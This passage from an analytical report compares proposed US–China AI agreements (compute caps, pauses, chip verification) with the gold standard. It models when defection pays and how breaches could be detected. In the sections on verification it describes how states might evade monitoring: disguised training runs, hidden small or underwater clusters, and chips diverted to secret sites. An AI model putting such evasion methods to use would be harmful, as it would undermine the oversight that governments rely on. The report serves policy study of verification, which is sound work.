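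OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit between the two, which companies would adopt individually. It is based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on a series of loss levels and would not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods lower the loss without more computing power, so this limit would not loosen as methods improve, as a compute cap does. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but warned that other measures would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a developer could stay at the agreed loss and keep improving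 its models.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, so a company that then increased its total computing power 3.3 times would be doing as much capabilities research as before. Companies would log all the work their chips did, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it divides its computing power, and plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk staff.

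## How an AI race differs from a run on gold

A country that stopped redeeming its currency for gold seldom endangered its neighbours. If the United States or China secretly broke a compute cap, the other might fear that it had only months to respond before it fell behind for good. This is the most serious of several differences between an AI agreement and the gold standard. Some of the others are smaller than they seem, because a suspended gold promise was harder to restore, and a broken one harder to punish, than people usually think.

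### Restoring a limit after a suspension

When the Bank of England resumed gold payments in 1821, a pound bought the same weight of gold as in 1797. Suppose the United States and China suspended a cap of 10²⁴ operations for a year and then restored it. They could delete the models they had trained in the meantime, although neither could easily prove that it had kept no copies. But their researchers would still know how they had trained them, so the same cap would allow more capable models than before. To restore the old limit in substance, the two governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations at the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, or about 3.3 × 10²³ at the threefold rate from earlier work on language models. Some of the progress would have happened under the cap anyway, unless the treaty also banned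 the research.

Suspending the gold standard was not fully reversible either. Britain learnt after 1931 that it could manage with a floating pound, and then did not want to return to gold. When Britain resumed gold payments in 1821, it had to bring its prices down, but it did not have to give up the victories it had financed with paper money.

Governments could also restore a limit on AI without undoing what anyone had learned in the meantime if the treaty controlled chips instead of knowledge. Using a new method on a large scale takes many chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor. The processor could prove to other countries what a chip had computed, or stop the chip from doing work that broke agreed rules.

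Monitoring large clusters works less well as the number of chips needed for a dangerous project falls. Plan A, a proposal for a US–China agreement from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, would make research on algorithms public, relying on inspectors to watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. The worry backslashN raised about small, unmonitored clusters applies to this plan.

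### What a lead is worth

A government that left gold could print money and cut interest rates, but its neighbours could do the same the next day. In an AI race, governments fear that a rival's lead will grow, because a country with better AI can use it to build even better AI. Aarne and Petrie think laggards might find it practically impossible to catch up while that growth continued.

Some gold suspensions also came at moments of great danger. Paper money helped Britain outlast Napoleon, and defeat would have been far worse than losing its credit. But Britain's suspension did not force France to abandon gold and silver, and France kept to them throughout the wars. By contrast, if one side broke an AI limit, the other would face direct pressure to break it too.

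An AI lead might not be decisive, however, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that AI will give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its routines or disconnect its systems from networks. Even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

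In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might attack first. The lead could therefore be dangerous even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

### Who punishes a breach

Investors could mark down a doubtful currency every day, as they did in London whenever the war with Napoleon went badly. They sold to protect themselves, so nobody had to organise the punishment. Because no such market exists for an AI agreement, a government would learn of a breach from inspectors or spies, and its leaders would have to decide how to respond.

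Bondholders were fairly lenient. Argentina borrowed heavily in the late 1880s while its gold payments were suspended, and American Treasury yields hardly moved in 1933 when Congress cancelled the gold clauses. A rival that restarted its own AI programme in response would hurt the country that broke its commitment more than a small rise in borrowing costs would, but it would also harm itself.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower to work out when a threat to restart is credible. If one cheats, the other weighs the share of control it would regain by racing, allowing for the chance of a catastrophe, against the extra expense and danger. In the main example, a full race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The regained control is worth 1.2 units and the extra expense and danger come to 0.8, so the cheated country restarts.

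Gan also tries a scenario in which a race begun at the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. Bondholders never had this problem, because selling a doubtful bond did not make them less safe. Governments that think a race would be more dangerous have more to gain from an agreement, but they also find it harder to credibly threaten to end it.

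### What outsiders can see

A country might manage to train an AI model in secret, but the Bank of England could not have secretly suspended gold payments, because anyone could check by taking a note to its counter. The Bank's weekly accounts could still mislead, as in 1866, when its reserve probably included notes borrowed for the night.

Hiding a training run is difficult in a data centre that inspectors already watch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test that caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it required 93 percent more computing power to train an equally good model. A project that needed 10,000 chips without the disguise would need more than 19,000 with it to finish in the same time.

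Undeclared data centres are a greater worry. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think that a fuller search would still leave about a million unaccounted for. How easily satellites could find those chips depends on how many are together:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but needs large cooling equipment that is rare on buildings of that size.
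- With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's.
- A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

A program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They concede that the lower figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

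A government could also try to hide training in underwater data centres or by spreading it over many small clusters, as Baker and colleagues (2025) mention in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply the power that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs, about 130 megawatts.

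Inspecting AI would also expose more than publishing a gold reserve did, since a reserve figure revealed nothing about the army's weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to see military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Gan's model omits this loss of secrecy from its monitoring costs, so it probably understates what governments would have to accept.

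AI models' abilities are harder to observe than chips. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How quickly a lead opens

Gold runs could also be quick. Britain's in 1931 lasted about ten weeks. France and the United States could lend Britain reserves during the run, but a country that has fallen behind in AI has no obvious lender. Aarne and Petrie suggest an agreement similar to a loan, in which leading countries share access to their best models, though a leader would give up much of its advantage by doing so.

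Estimates of the current US lead over China in AI vary. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts put the United States about six months ahead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a performance gap of about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. A percentage of a test score and a number of months measure different things, so these estimates may conflict less than they seem to. Two governments negotiating a pause would still have trouble agreeing on who was ahead.

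Gan's model offers some reassurance about short leads. The follower copies much of its progress from the leader, and if the leader stops, less and less is left to copy. In the simplest version of the model, catching up takes

ln(1 + u) / δ months

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.13, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months after the leader halts.

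However, that time shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply, because both keep adding chips. A follower that began cheating later would have more chips to cheat with. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

| Months since the pause began | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter it | Is the agreement still worth its cost? |
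|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

Inspectors could deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 units if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and restarts the race. A 32 percent chance of being caught lowers the expected value of cheating to 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so a country gains nothing by cheating. As the window shortens, maintaining that 32 percent chance requires more inspection, and after month 18.9 the inspection costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

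The agreement would hold until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. With a two-month delay in responding, it would end earlier, in month 10.9. Under Plan A, the pause would last five years.

The more alike the two countries are, the less time each has. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The narrowing gap that China Daily describes would therefore make an agreement harder to keep, though it might make China more willing to sign one.

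Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The direction of the change is more dependable because it follows from the growth in chips. Aarne and Petrie mention the option of capping each country's total stock of AI chips, which would slow the process.

### What a surprise defector gains

Critics of AI agreements argue that the temptation to cheat would be too strong for any agreement to last. Aarne and Petrie answer that the temptation depends on how much a surprise defector gains before the other side can respond. They give mutual compliance a value of 1 and winning the race a value of U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, the agreement is stable when

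U × (1 − p) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, w has to stay below 74 percent. An even race would give each side a 50 percent chance, so surprise would have to raise one side's odds to almost three to one to reach that limit. The limit is sensitive to U. It falls to 56 percent if winning is worth 2, though a 33 percent chance of catastrophe would raise it again to about 75 percent.

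Aarne and Petrie add that if p is high enough, nobody would defect even if certain to win. They put this threshold at 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the threshold is one-third rather than two-thirds, so the error makes agreements look less stable than their model implies.

Another assumption, that losing is worth 0, has the opposite effect. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a government would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe that destroyed both. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on w in the first example would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

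Their argument also helps in choosing between two ways of using the special chips. In a verification agreement, the chips only prove what they have computed. A country that catches its rival cheating can drop the limits at once, so the cheater gains little from surprise. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and the main parties must sign any change to the rules. This is less safe than it looks, because a country that secretly found a way around the locks would be racing against rivals whose chips were still locked, and it could refuse to sign the change that would unlock them.

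Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a verification agreement to be more stable in most circumstances. But every party still owns unrestricted chips, so if the agreement failed, it could fail suddenly and start a very fast race.

### Doubt about the other side

A country can use Aarne and Petrie's inequality to decide whether to break an agreement that its rival would otherwise keep. In a crisis, the country may also doubt that its rival will keep the agreement. A simple model made for this report includes that doubt.

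Two countries have agreed to a limit, and each chooses whether to comply without knowing what the other will do. If either defects, the race restarts and each country loses L, which includes the risk of catastrophe. A country that defects first raises the expected value of its prize by G and lowers its rival's by the same amount. Each country thinks its rival will defect with probability q. The table gives one country's payoffs relative to what it gets if both comply.

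| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It complies** | 0 | −L − G |
| **It defects** | G − L | −L |

Complying is worth −q(L + G) on average, and defecting is worth (1 − q)G − L. Complying is therefore better only if

(1 − q)L > G

If L is 30 and G is 10, the country complies until it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to defect. If G is 20 instead, that threshold falls to one-third.

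Defecting improves a country's position in the race by G whatever its rival does, because it either wins a head start or denies the rival one. The country loses L by defecting only if the rival would have complied, since otherwise the race would happen anyway. So the more a country doubts its rival, the less it expects to lose by defecting. With the same L and G, two countries will keep the agreement if they trust each other and break it if they don't, much as investors' doubts could force a government off gold when it would otherwise have stayed on.

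### Faster verification and alarming incidents

Verification lowers G by shortening the defector's head start. Suppose each month before the rival detects the breach and responds is worth 2.5 units to the defector, and L is still 30.

| Months to detect and respond | G | Highest q at which compliance survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 83 percent |
| 4 | 10 | 67 percent |
| 8 | 20 | 33 percent |
| 12 | 30 | 0 |

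Responding quickly matters as much as detecting quickly. If inspectors find a breach in two months but the other government takes six to restart its programme, G is still 20. Gan's result about growing chip stocks suggests that each month of delay becomes more valuable to a cheating country as a pause goes on. If each month were eventually worth 5 units, a four-month delay would do as much harm as an eight-month delay at the start. Notice periods limit the head start of a country that leaves openly, but not of one that cheats.

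An incident raises q. Suppose each country thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will defect, and inspectors then find an undeclared data centre in one of them. If they would make such a discovery 60 percent of the time in a country that was about to defect, and 10 percent of the time in one that was not, perhaps because a company had hidden the site from its own government, q rises to

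(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

With G at 10, the worried country still complies, because 60 percent is below two-thirds. With G at 20, it defects. A rival that understands this will expect the defection and defect too, even if it never meant to. Whether a given discovery ends an agreement can therefore depend only on how fast each side can respond.

Aarne and Petrie expect the discovery of one secret site to make people suspect others, and suggest that the offender could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. In the example, suppose a thorough inspection finds nothing further 90 percent of the time if the country is innocent, and 20 percent of the time if it is not. A clean result would lower q from 60 to 25 percent, which is low enough for both agreements to survive. But the inspection would have to finish before the worried country acted.

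In another incident, a government might say it has lost chips that could really be in a secret data centre. If every chip needed a renewable licence to run, the other parties could refuse to renew the missing chips' licences. Aarne and Petrie propose this as a way to restore confidence without proving who was lying.

### Limits of the model, and third parties

The model treats the two countries as identical, but they are unlikely to be. A government that thinks catastrophe improbable would set L lower. If one country set L at 15 instead of 30, with G at 10, it would defect once q passed one-third, and its rival would have to take that into account. The less worried government therefore largely determines how much suspicion the agreement can withstand.

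Real governments also have options between complying and defecting, such as refusing one inspection, or answering a small breach with a small one of their own and waiting, which may give them time to find out what happened. The model also allows for only one decision, so it leaves out the concern for reputation that restrained countries under the gold standard.

Its most serious omission is everyone else. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. If any of them could break the agreement without its government, or if more countries joined and any one of them could restart the race, a party would have to worry about all the others at once. With n others, each likely to defect with probability q independently, compliance requires

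(1 − q)ⁿ × L > G

If L is 30 and G is 10, an agreement with one rival can hold as long as that rival is no more than 67 percent likely to defect. With two rivals, the limit is 42 percent each, and with ten it is about 10 percent. These figures overstate the danger if a government can control its own companies, or if a small developer's breach would not justify restarting the race.

A country that never signed causes a different problem. Suppose that, while both signatories comply, an outsider gains on them and costs each of them X, and that they would avoid this loss by racing. Compliance then requires

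(1 − q)(L − X) > G

With L at 30, G at 10 and X at 15, the highest tolerable q falls from two-thirds to one-third, as if G had doubled. Chip controls keep X small as long as an outsider needs many chips to catch up. If better training methods reduce that number, X grows, and the agreement can fail even if the two signatories trust each other as much as before.
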